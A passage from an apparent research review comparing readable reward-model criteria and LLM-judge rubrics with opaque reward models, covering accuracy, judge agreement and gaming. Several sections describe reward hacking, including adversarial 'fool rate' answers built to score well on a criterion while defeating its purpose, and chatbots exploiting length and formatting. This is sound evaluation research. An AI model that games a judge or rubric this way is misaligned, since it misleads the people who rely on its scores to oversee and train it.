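| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
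| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The features score 0.094 below the reward model on average, but about two thirds of that loss has little to do with legibility. A classifier that uses the embeddings directly already scores 0.063 below the reward model, and rewriting the embeddings as sparse features loses only another 0.031. A better embedding might therefore recover much of the loss without making the features harder to read. The current embeddings represent only the answers, so they mostly lack information about the prompt. On HH-RLHF, adding information about how each answer relates to its prompt raised the embedding classifier's score from 0.647 to 0.674.

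Two choices by Movva and colleagues probably make the features look better than they would in general use. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. They also say their predictor uses the whole sparse vector, so the 0.672 may partly reflect features whose names failed the checks described below.

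SARM seems to lose no accuracy. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models score better answers above worse ones, while Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model of the same family, scored 71.8. But the two models differ in more than the autoencoder, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for the same half-model with an ordinary scoring layer. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random weights of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the pretraining helps, though this doesn't show that it helps because people can name the features. The smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2.

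*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct comparison on two safety datasets and one about truthfulness. The method measures how far an answer's representation points along 256 directions from an existing autoencoder. Liu and colleagues chose directions whose features appeared much more often in good answers than in bad ones, or the reverse. The full representation gave accuracies of 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, and the 256 directions gave 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6%.

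That is almost no loss, but random directions did nearly as well, with 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Almost any reduction to a few hundred numbers evidently keeps most of the accuracy, so a high score is little evidence that the named features are the ones that matter. SparseRM also feeds its 256 measurements into a small neural network instead of adding them up, so even with perfect names, a reader wouldn't know how the features combine.

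*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) names the criteria before locating them in an embedding. A language model listed reasons why someone might choose each option in a pair, then condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The model compared options on each dimension, and a regression found the direction in the embedding that best matched its judgments. The method represents a person's preferences with one weight per dimension.

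In experiments with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films, each person made 20 choices. On choices not used for fitting, the ten named dimensions predicted 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions for dilemmas, and 6.8 points better for films. They also did at least about as well as the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most. The main comparisons do not include a model free to use all 4,096 numbers in the embedding, so they do not measure the full loss of accuracy from using named dimensions.

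The method looks less promising for chatbot answers. Fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure and clarity, captured only 6% of the variation among answers, compared with 15 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test these fifteen dimensions on people.

### Checking the names

Movva and colleagues did the most to check their descriptions of features. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and wrote a description, and the researchers kept the best of five attempts. GPT-5-mini then read 300 other pairs and decided which answer in each fitted the description better. A description passed if these decisions correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions passed.

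With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average was 0.33, so a name can be informative and still describe its feature only loosely. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this and advise treating a name as a starting point and looking at pairs with a range of values.

They also compared the features with reasons that annotators had written for their choices. A language model found that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. The matching was therefore fairly lenient, but the difference is large. Three outside researchers also rated 47 predictive features. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. These ratings are evidence of readability, since the researchers judged the descriptions and not whether the features behaved as described.

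A criterion's name can be accurate and still mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The pairs suggest that this was because sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. An auditor might instead infer that the annotators disliked environmentalism, although three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Even if irrelevance explains the result, a reward model could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

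The checks on the other methods are less thorough. For SARM, GPT-4o read passages that activated a feature, described the pattern and rated its consistency, but the descriptions were not tested on new passages. Some published examples fit their descriptions badly. The passages for "ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer further questions, so the positive weight on that feature may partly reward a polite ending. Zhang and colleagues admit that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

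Liu and colleagues looked up the ten most prominent features of their truthfulness model on Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions. Only four related directly to judging whether a statement is correct, and one of those was about jokes and pranks. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not compare their dimensions with an independent list. They note that the dimensions may inherit the biases of the language model that proposed them.

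### When "good reasoning" means a finished answer

A feature can separate good answers from bad ones and have a sensible name, but track something other than what the name describes. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pieces of model-written reasoning with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a language model's representations of these texts and kept the features that best distinguished the two groups.

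The selected features separated the groups cleanly, with a silhouette score of 0.79 on a measure of how distinct clusters are, where 1 is the maximum. All the features together scored 0.005. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the autoencoder had found what makes reasoning good.

Simpler methods picked up much of the same difference. A classifier using only the frequencies of words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts. One using only a text's length, whether its reasoning section had a proper end, and whether its final answer was in a box reached about 0.70, though with wide variation between test runs. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. An autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the selected features mostly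 reflect whether the solution is complete, and that the 0.79 comes from fitting and selecting features on the same data.

The study is small, with single runs, and its rewards came from reinforcement learning, not human preferences. But the same problem could affect SARM. Its feature for "calculations and programming" has a positive weight, and two of the three passages published with it end in a boxed answer. The feature may detect mathematics, finished solutions, or both. Rewarding finished solutions is often reasonable, but an auditor who thought the weight rewarded technical skill would misjudge how a chatbot could raise its score.

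Movva and colleagues control for one confound, length. Adding a few other features of form to the same regression, such as whether the answer reaches a conclusion, would take little work and would show which of the named criteria still predict the outcome.

### Editing the criteria

A readable account is most useful if people can correct what they object to. Deleting a line from an ARGO rubric doesn't change the reward model, so a developer would have to train the chatbot with a judge that uses the edited rubric, or use what the rubric revealed to collect better data. Sodhi and colleagues say it remains unclear how reliably removing a criterion produces the intended change in the trained model. They call for experiments that edit a rubric, train a model on the resulting scores, and check for both the old fault and new ones. They also note that ARGO writes one rubric for a whole domain, which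 may be too coarse when the domain includes both sales reports and legal documents. They propose adding criteria specific to each prompt to a shared core.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues took a step in this direction by editing the data. The strongest preference they found in LMArena was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer properly refused a harmful request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. They report that an earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), missed this preference for unsafe answers. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 most extreme pairs and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its performance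 on other subjects did not measurably change.

This is good evidence that reading a feature can lead to a useful repair, since a person had to decide that the voters were wrong. But nobody trained a chatbot on the repaired scores to see whether, for example, it started refusing harmless requests, so this isn't the full experiment that Sodhi and colleagues want.

SARM allows a more direct edit, because a developer can change a feature's weight without retraining. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one feature that was often active in safe answers. The scores of safe answers to safety questions rose, while other scores barely moved. This selectivity is useful, but the rise was almost guaranteed because the chosen feature was already active in those answers. Testing whether the feature's name is accurate would require answers that are safe in unfamiliar ways.

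Wojtowicz and colleagues let people edit the model's account of their preferences. After each choice, participants in two groups saw three inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale. The table shows how much the edits improved predictions of the same person's other choices, compared with predictions from the named dimensions alone.

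| | Keep or remove | Change the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points (not significant) | +2.6 points |

For these results, the researchers chose how much weight to give the edits by testing settings on other participants. With the settings used during the experiment, only the keep-or-remove edits for dilemmas produced a significant gain (1.8 points). People can evidently correct a model through named criteria, but the benefit depends on how much weight the model gives their edits.

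Participants also compared summaries of their preferences with and without the edits, and on average they preferred the edited version in all four cases. For films, they clearly preferred the summaries that included their keep-or-remove edits, although those edits did not improve accuracy. A developer who relied on user approval would have counted those edits as an improvement.

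## Rubrics extracted from human preferences: accuracy, clarity and gaming

ARGO wrote its rubrics to match a reward model. A developer can also extract a rubric directly from preference pairs. The developer then looks for a rubric that matches people's choices, and that rubric might show what those people were rewarding.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to choose between answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* starts from choices that people have already made and looks for a short constitution that lets a judge reproduce as many of them as possible. The method has five steps:

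1. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program converts the principles into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A judge applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and says which answer it favours or that it is irrelevant.
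5. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the top few.

This ranking favours broad principles. Out of 100 pairs, a principle that applies to 60 and is correct on 40 of them has a net score of 20, so it ranks above one that applies to 15 and is correct on all of them, which scores 15.

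One experiment reversed every label in a set of human choices, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% on new pairs. A judge can therefore follow a rubric that contradicts its default preferences. With the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them.

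The principles can still be useful to an auditor. In a separate test on three datasets, preferring the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of choices in Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and 58% in PRISM. In AlpacaEval, preferring a numbered list matched 73% of the choices it applied to, but it applied to only 12% of pairs. These matches don't prove that anyone chose answers for those reasons. Different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, as Rudin found with prediction models. A constitution without objectionable principles also doesn't show that the data are free of bias, since a short list can include only the most prominent habits.

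### Auto-Rubric

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method now known as Auto-Rubric, which tests criteria earlier in the process. A language model writes criteria for a single pair, and a judge uses them to pick a winner. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On human-labelled pairs, this raised the share of correct verdicts from 86% to 96%. That is a modest achievement, since the judge tested each set of criteria on the same pair the model had written it for.

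The program then reduces the pool of criteria to a small, varied set. It looks for the set $R$ with the highest coding rate:

$$C(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E^{\top}E\right)$$

Each column of $E$ is the embedding of one criterion, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant grows when the embeddings point in different directions. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion gives a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10, a near-duplicate (with a cosine similarity of 0.9) raises it to 0.88, and an exact duplicate leaves it at 0.80. At each step, the program adds the criterion that raises the coding rate most, and it stops when there are no more gains. The coding rate does not measure accuracy, so a varied set could still consist of criteria that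 each fit only one pair.

Xie and colleagues found that after 70 preference pairs, new criteria mostly repeated old ones. They grouped the roughly 60 that remained under five headings, such as factual accuracy and strict compliance with the user's requirements. The language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2 with this rubric and 74.4% without it. A reward model built on the same model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%.

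Most of the 80.9% came from what the judge already knew, so the result doesn't mean that 70 pairs can replace 26 million. With a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, the same rubric raised the score only from 43.8% to 45.4%, while a reward model built on the same model reached 86.5%. Constitutions from the Inverse Constitutional AI method did nearly as well as Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-8B (79.7%) and slightly better with the larger Qwen3-32B (82.6% against 82.3%).

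### How the Amazon audit compared rubrics

Researchers at Amazon compared these two methods with four other sources of rubrics. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) also included:

- AutoRule, from Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, which has a reasoning model explain why the preferred answer won, turns the explanations into rules and merges the duplicates.
- CritiQ, which extracts reusable criteria from human preferences and was designed for judging the quality of data.
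- AgentEval, which derives criteria from a description of the task and uses no preferences at all.
- PReMISE, their own method, which lists the differences between the answers in each pair and merges them into about 20 criteria.

They ran every method on four preference datasets, using 1,000 pairs from each to extract a rubric and up to 3,000 others to test how accurately it predicted the preference labels. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the labels are based on GPT-4's scores, so accuracy there means agreement with another model. Three judges applied each rubric in two formats, either giving a verdict directly or scoring every criterion first. The accuracy figures below are averages over all of these.

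Besides measuring accuracy, Roy and colleagues had three language models check whether each criterion was well formed, meaning that it covers one quality, doesn't contradict itself, can be checked from the prompt and answer alone, is concrete enough to apply, and has a clear scope. A criterion gets one point for each check it passes. The researchers also measured judge agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when different judges give identical scores and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. They also measured applicability, which is the share of a rubric's criteria that are relevant to a typical prompt, and the fool rate, which is the share of deliberately deceptive answers that get a high score on a criterion while violating its purpose.

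| Rubric source | Criteria (average) | Well formed (out of 5) | Judge agreement | Applicability (UltraFeedback only) | Fool rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3 | 3.44 | .558 | .630 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3.94 | .319 | .030 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 26 | 2.12 | .513 | .403 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 6 | 4.40 | .358 | .753 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
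| AgentEval | 4 | 3.38 | .582 | .824 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, as extracted | 20 | 4.21 | .531 | .577 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, selected for accuracy | 20 | 3.83 | .499 | .340 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, reworded against gaming | 18 | 4.39 | .519 | .577 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

None of these measures captures legibility, because nobody tested the rubrics on people, though a well-formed criterion should be easier to check. Low applicability creates a different problem for an auditor. If few criteria are relevant to a prompt, the judge has to decide mostly on grounds the rubric doesn't mention.

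### What selecting for accuracy cost

PReMISE at first favoured criteria that often distinguished the two answers, whichever answer won. For example, answers often differ in length, but the longer one may win only half the time. Roy and colleagues then kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the well-formed score, which is the average number of five checks that a criterion passes, fell from 4.21 to 3.83. Applicability on UltraFeedback also fell from .577 to .340, or from about 12 of the 20 criteria being relevant to each prompt to about 7.

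This is direct evidence of a trade-off, but selection improved accuracy much more on one dataset than on the others, for a similar loss of clarity. The well-formed score fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points on all four datasets. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, but by only one or two on each of the other three, which people labelled.

The other rubrics suggest that the trade-off is not general. CritiQ's criteria were twice as well formed as AutoRule's but were almost equally accurate, at 68.1% against 68.2%. One AutoRule criterion reads "Prioritize correctness, simplicity, and practical applicability using tested methods and realistic data". It asks for five things at once, so a reader can't tell which one earned or lost the point. CritiQ separates qualities such as correctness and completeness. Accuracy varies by less than four points across the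 whole table, and the margin of error on a single dataset with 3,000 test pairs is already between one and two points.

Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy, but its criteria applied to only 3% of UltraFeedback prompts, and judges agreed on them least. Many were about a single question, such as how to convert pounds to ounces or encode a message with a particular cipher. A few of those extracted from another dataset were in Polish or German. The five headings that Xie and colleagues published are much more general, and favoured one answer over the other in 72% to 98% of test pairs. The audit's run may therefore be a poor guide to how readable the method's rubrics usually are, but it does show that a rubric can have the highest accuracy even when its criteria rarely apply.

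### The same judges without a rubric

An appendix to the audit helps to explain this result. Roy and colleagues also gave the judges no rubric at all. In one of the six combinations of judge and format, the judge often refused to answer in the required form, which makes that score meaningless. Average accuracy in the other five was:

| Judge's instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 68.7% |
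| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, selected for accuracy | 68.5% |
| AgentEval | 68.2% |
| AutoRule | 68.1% |
| CritiQ | 67.9% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 67.8% |
| PReMISE, as extracted | 65.1% |

No rubric made the judges more accurate on average. Selecting PReMISE's criteria for accuracy mostly undid the harm the original rubric caused. AgentEval's criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance) did as well as most of those extracted from 1,000 preference pairs.

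One likely reason is that the judges' instructions say that not every criterion applies to every comparison and tell the judge to use its own judgment in weighing them. A judge with Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria will usually find none relevant and decide as it would have anyway. Auto-Rubric's high accuracy then comes mostly from the judge. The selected PReMISE rubric may have benefited in the same way, since fewer of its criteria applied. Comparing accuracy between prompts where many criteria apply and prompts where few do would test this explanation.

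The best rubrics match a judge whose criteria are unwritten, so in one sense the legibility tax here is zero. But if the judge can ignore the rubric, that match is little evidence of whether readable criteria would be enough on their own. Another of the audit's tests measures this more directly. DeepSeek-V3 scored both answers on every criterion, and a regression predicted the label from the differences in those scores, so anything outside the criteria could affect the prediction only through the scores. Auto-Rubric's accuracy fell to 63.7% on this test, while PReMISE reached 66.5% as extracted and 68.5% after selection.

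The criteria in the original PReMISE rubric evidently contained useful information, but the judge didn't weigh them well. On UltraFeedback, DeepSeek-V3 picked the preferred answer 73.4% of the time when it read that rubric and gave a direct verdict, and 70.4% when it scored each criterion first. The regression reached 80.4% with the same criteria. A regression can learn to give a criterion little or even negative weight, whereas a judge that reads "the response should" will treat meeting the criterion as a virtue. For example, one UltraFeedback criterion requires exactly three bullet points under each category, which users rarely want.

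Adding the regression's weights to the rubric would therefore recover accuracy with little loss of clarity, as it did for e-rater's 12 features. A reader would have 20 more numbers to check and could object to any of them. The scores would still depend on how DeepSeek-V3 interprets each criterion.

The audit does not include a trained reward model, so it cannot show how much more accurate an opaque evaluator trained on far more data would be on these labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a black-box reward model may be the better choice when accuracy matters most.

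### Are readable criteria easier to game?

To measure the fool rate, Roy and colleagues had one language model read a criterion and write answers that should score well on it while defeating its purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 0 to 10. A third model, which did not see the scores, then decided whether each answer that scored 7 or higher deserved its score. The researchers planned 500 attempts per criterion.

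PReMISE's criteria had a fool rate of 46.4%, compared with 33.0% for AgentEval's. Roy and colleagues argue that precise criteria give an attacker a clearer target. An attacker can imitate the signs of a good answer that a criterion names, but a criterion like "helpfulness" names few. Roy and colleagues attribute Auto-Rubric's low fool rate partly to criteria that rarely apply, and such criteria don't help a developer who needs a rubric for ordinary prompts.

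The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. Inverse Constitutional AI produced some of the vaguest principles, such as "Select the response that provides clear context", and had the highest fool rate, 51.7%. AutoRule's poorly formed rules were almost as easy to exploit. Criteria about form may instead be easier to satisfy dishonestly than criteria about substance, however precise the criteria are. For example, one Inverse Constitutional AI principle rewards listing benefits in bullet points, which an answer can do whether or not the benefits are real. The audit doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

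Agreement among judges does not keep them from being fooled, because judges who read a criterion the same way can all be fooled by the same answer. On HH-RLHF, judges agreed strongly about the three principles from Inverse Constitutional AI (.805), but the fool rate was 69%, the highest in the audit.

#### Rewording the criteria

Roy and colleagues then had a language model revise PReMISE's criteria, using examples of answers that had wrongly scored well or badly. The model could make seven kinds of edit, including specifying when a criterion applies, naming things that deserve no credit, and capping the score of an answer with a serious fault. The researchers accepted an edit only if it lowered the fool rate on separate examples without making the judges less reliable.

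The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Accuracy barely changed, judge agreement fell from .531 to .519, and the well-formed score rose from 4.21 to 4.39. Removing the reliability condition lowered the fool rate further, to 29.9%, but agreement fell to .488 and judges changed their verdicts more often when they repeated a comparison.

Making these criteria more precise therefore made them harder to game, as long as the added detail specified what should not count. The original criteria are mostly single sentences, whereas a revised one can have up to 150 words, so a rubric of 18 could run to 2,700. Each criterion may be clearer, but a reader would need much longer to check the whole list. ARGO's search had moved away from similar caps as its rubrics became more accurate, though the caps did not visibly reduce accuracy in this audit.

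A developer would probably want to both select criteria for accuracy and reword them. Rewording the selected criteria lowered their fool rate from 43% to 38% and improved their form slightly. It also reduced judge agreement from .499 to about .47 and the regression's accuracy by about one point.

#### How far to trust the fool rate

The fool rate depends on a language model to classify answers as exploits. Roy and colleagues compared that model with three human annotators on 42 high-scoring answers. The model flagged 22 as exploits, and a majority of the annotators agreed on 16 of them, a precision of 72.7%. It missed three of the 19 exploits that the annotators identified. With only 22 flagged answers, the 95% confidence interval for the precision is about 52% to 87%. Most of the false alarms were technically correct answers written in a suspicious style, so part of the fool rate's drop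 to 36.0% could reflect a change in style.

The attacks also came from a single model that wrote answers without learning how they scored. A chatbot in training gets that feedback many thousands of times and could find weaknesses that the attacker missed. Roy and colleagues therefore describe the fool rate as a lower bound, though the verifier's false alarms inflate it.

Most importantly, every attacker in the audit had read the criterion, so the experiment compares readable criteria with one another but cannot show whether reading them helped the attackers. Testing that would require a second group of attackers who see only the scores. The success of BABEL's essays against e-rater suggests that reading the criteria can help, but a chatbot can also learn to exploit a reward model that nobody can read.

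Two training experiments suggest that readable criteria can be safer than opaque ones. Xie and colleagues used their rubric to label preference pairs and trained a chatbot on them. Its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 54.2% to 57.0% when the scoring corrected for style. With the same correction, the win rate of a chatbot trained with an opaque reward model fell from 55.1% to 50.3%, which suggests that this chatbot had relied more on length and formatting. Wang and Xiong report that adding their extracted rules to a reward model's score reduced gaming over two rounds of training, compared with using the reward model alone.

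Both experiments explicitly favored concise answers when applying the readable criteria. Xie and colleagues credit the result partly to their rubric's emphasis on clarity and conciseness. Wang and Xiong manually added an instruction telling the model that checked their rules to give credit only to concise answers. These results are good evidence that developers can write criteria against kinds of gaming they know about, but much weaker evidence about kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

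## Written rubrics that do not determine the judge's verdict

In the Amazon audit, none of the rubrics made the judges more accurate on average, and the instructions let the judges decide how to weigh the criteria. A person can understand such a rubric fully and still be unable to predict which answer the judge will choose. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where the rubric doesn't settle the verdict and the judge gives one without stating the extra assumption it needed. The term describes the judge's output, not its reasoning or intent.

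### Two criteria and two weightings

Suppose a rubric asks for answers that are complete and concise, and a judge scores each quality out of 10. Answer A gets 9 for completeness and 4 for concision, and answer B gets 6 and 8.

| Weights (completeness / concision) | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 7.5 | 6.6 | A |
| 40% / 60% | 6.0 | 7.2 | B |

Two people can agree on all four scores and still disagree about the winner. If $w$ is the weight on completeness, A's lead is $3w - 4(1-w) = 7w - 4$, so A wins when completeness gets more than about 57% of the weight.

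Pan and colleagues propose checking the whole range of weightings that a rubric permits. If $W$ is that range, the rubric supports a verdict for A only when

$$\min_{w \in W}\,\big(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B\big) > 0$$

If the rubric's author says completeness should count for 50% to 70%, A's lead could be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.9, so the range does not settle which answer wins. If the range is 60% to 80%, A leads by 0.2 to 1.6 and wins whatever the exact weight.

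Under a proposal called identified-first evaluation, an evaluator first reports the winners that hold for every permitted weighting. If the remaining pairs also need a winner, someone has to declare a further priority, and the record shows which verdicts depend on it. The developer then compares the verdicts with people's choices, because people may disagree with a verdict even when it follows from the rubric.

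### How judges fill the gap

To test judges on such conflicts, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, which has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions. Each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judges saw only a list of which answer did better on each criterion. The instructions said that an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to reply that the winner was undetermined. The instructions also banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

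Six open-weight models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, got every clear case right, but on the 1,345 conflicts they still named a winner between 9% of the time (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% of the time (GLM-4-9B). Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. When the answers were swapped, GLM-4-9B chose the same position in 766 conflicts, and so picked the opposite answer. In 577 cases across the six models, a judge picked the same answer in both orders. That answer had always won on more criteria, so the choice matched the majority vote that the instructions had banned.

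Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. But better reasoning can't recover a priority that the rubric's author never stated. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, reading the full text each time. It never named a winner when given the explicit rule. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it didn't state the priority it had used. The output format also changed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

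The same model stated its priorities more often on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between open-ended answers. It gave 36 verdicts despite finding a conflict, and stated a priority in 29 of them. TradeoffBench also contains many conflicts by design, so its rates don't show how often judges fill such gaps in ordinary use.

### Whose scores go into the rule

Even a complete rule can give different winners if people and judges score the criteria differently. On 23 MultiPref pairs, four human raters all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol, following the strict rule, still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments. In those 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which showed no conflict.

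Pan and colleagues found a similar effect with no language model involved. They applied the strict rule to each rater's own criterion scores and compared the result with that rater's overall choice. The two disagreed in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of three other raters instead, disagreement rose to 28.8%. The 0.6% may be too low, because raters who already have a favourite might adjust their criterion scores to match it. But the difference shows that a word like "helpful" can be easy to read and still lead different people to choose different winners.

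Declaring priorities settles more cases but adds errors. In HUMAINE, a dataset of 30,425 comparisons between chatbots, people judged task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, and also chose an overall winner. The strict rule decided 78.0% of the comparisons and contradicted 0.9% of people's clear choices. Pan and colleagues then allowed any weighting that gave each criterion between 20% and 40%. This decided another 756 comparisons, in which three criteria favoured one chatbot and the fourth favoured the other. Any three criteria have at least 60% of the weight under these limits, so the chatbot they favour wins. The error rate among these new verdicts was 3.9%.

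A different version let safety count for up to 55% of the weight. The other three criteria could then have as little as 45% combined, so the rule no longer named a winner when those three favored one candidate and safety favored the other. This withheld 238 verdicts. Readers can at least see the limit on safety's weight and argue for a higher or lower one.

Inferring priorities from people's choices was less reliable. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices from each of 80 MultiPref raters to narrow the range of possible weights. The narrower ranges were enough to decide 110 more comparisons, with an error rate of 15% where the rater had a clear preference.

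### Clearer wording and expert judgment

A rubric can also leave the boundary between two scores unclear. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer marked by three human examiners and three model judges. They agreed on the facts, including which citation the candidate had failed to name, but disagreed about which band of marks the answer belonged in. One examiner took a strict view, two chose the upper band, and the models chose the middle. The same split occurred in all three contested cases on that question, and the exam regulation did not specify which band was correct.

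An obvious remedy is to rewrite the clauses that judges read differently. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from three companies. An editor model split each rubric into clauses, and the judges applied them to a sample of texts. The editor then rewrote the most disputed clauses without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

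| Benchmark | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR (dialogue) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim measure agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with people with a different statistic for each benchmark. Only the rise in agreement among judges on SummEval met the standard they had set in advance. Rewriting the control clauses barely changed that agreement, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. The judges came no closer to the experts, though the margin of error allows for a small gain or loss.

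Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor could not know which reading the experts intended. It could make a clause clear and still lead every judge to apply it in the same wrong way. They suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. HealthBench was a weak test of the method because the editor changed only 5 of its 34 criteria, affecting 15% of the judgments.

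### One overall verdict or a score for each criterion

A developer can also have the judge score each criterion separately. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends a separate request to the model for each one, so that a good impression of one quality doesn't influence the score for another. Separate scores also show which criteria the judge applies badly, which a single overall score would hide. In one of the paper's tests, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the overly short answers but only 14% of the overly long ones.

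Separate scoring can reduce accuracy, though. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) used 3,785 comparisons to measure how often Qwen2.5-VL-32B, acting as the judge, matched people's choices between two programs written for the same task.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 60.4% |
| Five existing methods that score each program on each criterion | 48.1–55.0% |
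| Direct comparison of the programs on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Direct comparison, with tied criteria split into finer ones | 62.2% |
| One overall verdict, with guidance from human choices | 64.4% |
| Full CriterAlign method, including the guidance | 66.3% |

The existing methods scored each program on its own and then compared totals, which can lose information. If two web pages both have a working menu, both pass that criterion, even if one menu is much easier to use. Asking which page has the better menu captures that difference, and this change alone recovered the loss.

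The full method also discards any criterion on which the winner changes when the programs swap places. Its guidance comes from a separate fifth of the data, where another model looked for recurring differences between people's choices and the judge's. Guidance accounts for much of the final improvement, since it raised the single verdict to 64.4% and the rest of the method added only 1.9 points. Without guidance, comparing by criterion and splitting ties gained 1.8 points over the single verdict.

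Even with this modest gain, readers can't fully check the final verdict. In CriterAlign's last step, a judge looks at the criterion results and decides how much each one matters. Li and colleagues prefer this to fixed weights because a serious bug may matter more than several small advantages in style. That is reasonable, but a reader who sees one program win on correctness and the other on style still can't tell from the criteria which will win overall. ARGO's rubrics had a similar gap after their explicit weights were removed.

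#### RAND's grading study

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, found a larger loss of accuracy. They tested graders on four tasks: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA sequences. Experts had scored all of them. The researchers measured error as the average distance from the expert score, as a share of the scale, so a score one point off on a scale of 0 to 6 counts as 0.17.

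The simplest grader received the whole rubric in one prompt and returned one score. Another method split the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria. Dev and colleagues tried it on the essays and the harmful requests, with these errors:

| Model | Essays, single rubric | Essays, split rubric | Harmful requests, single rubric | Harmful requests, split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
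| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
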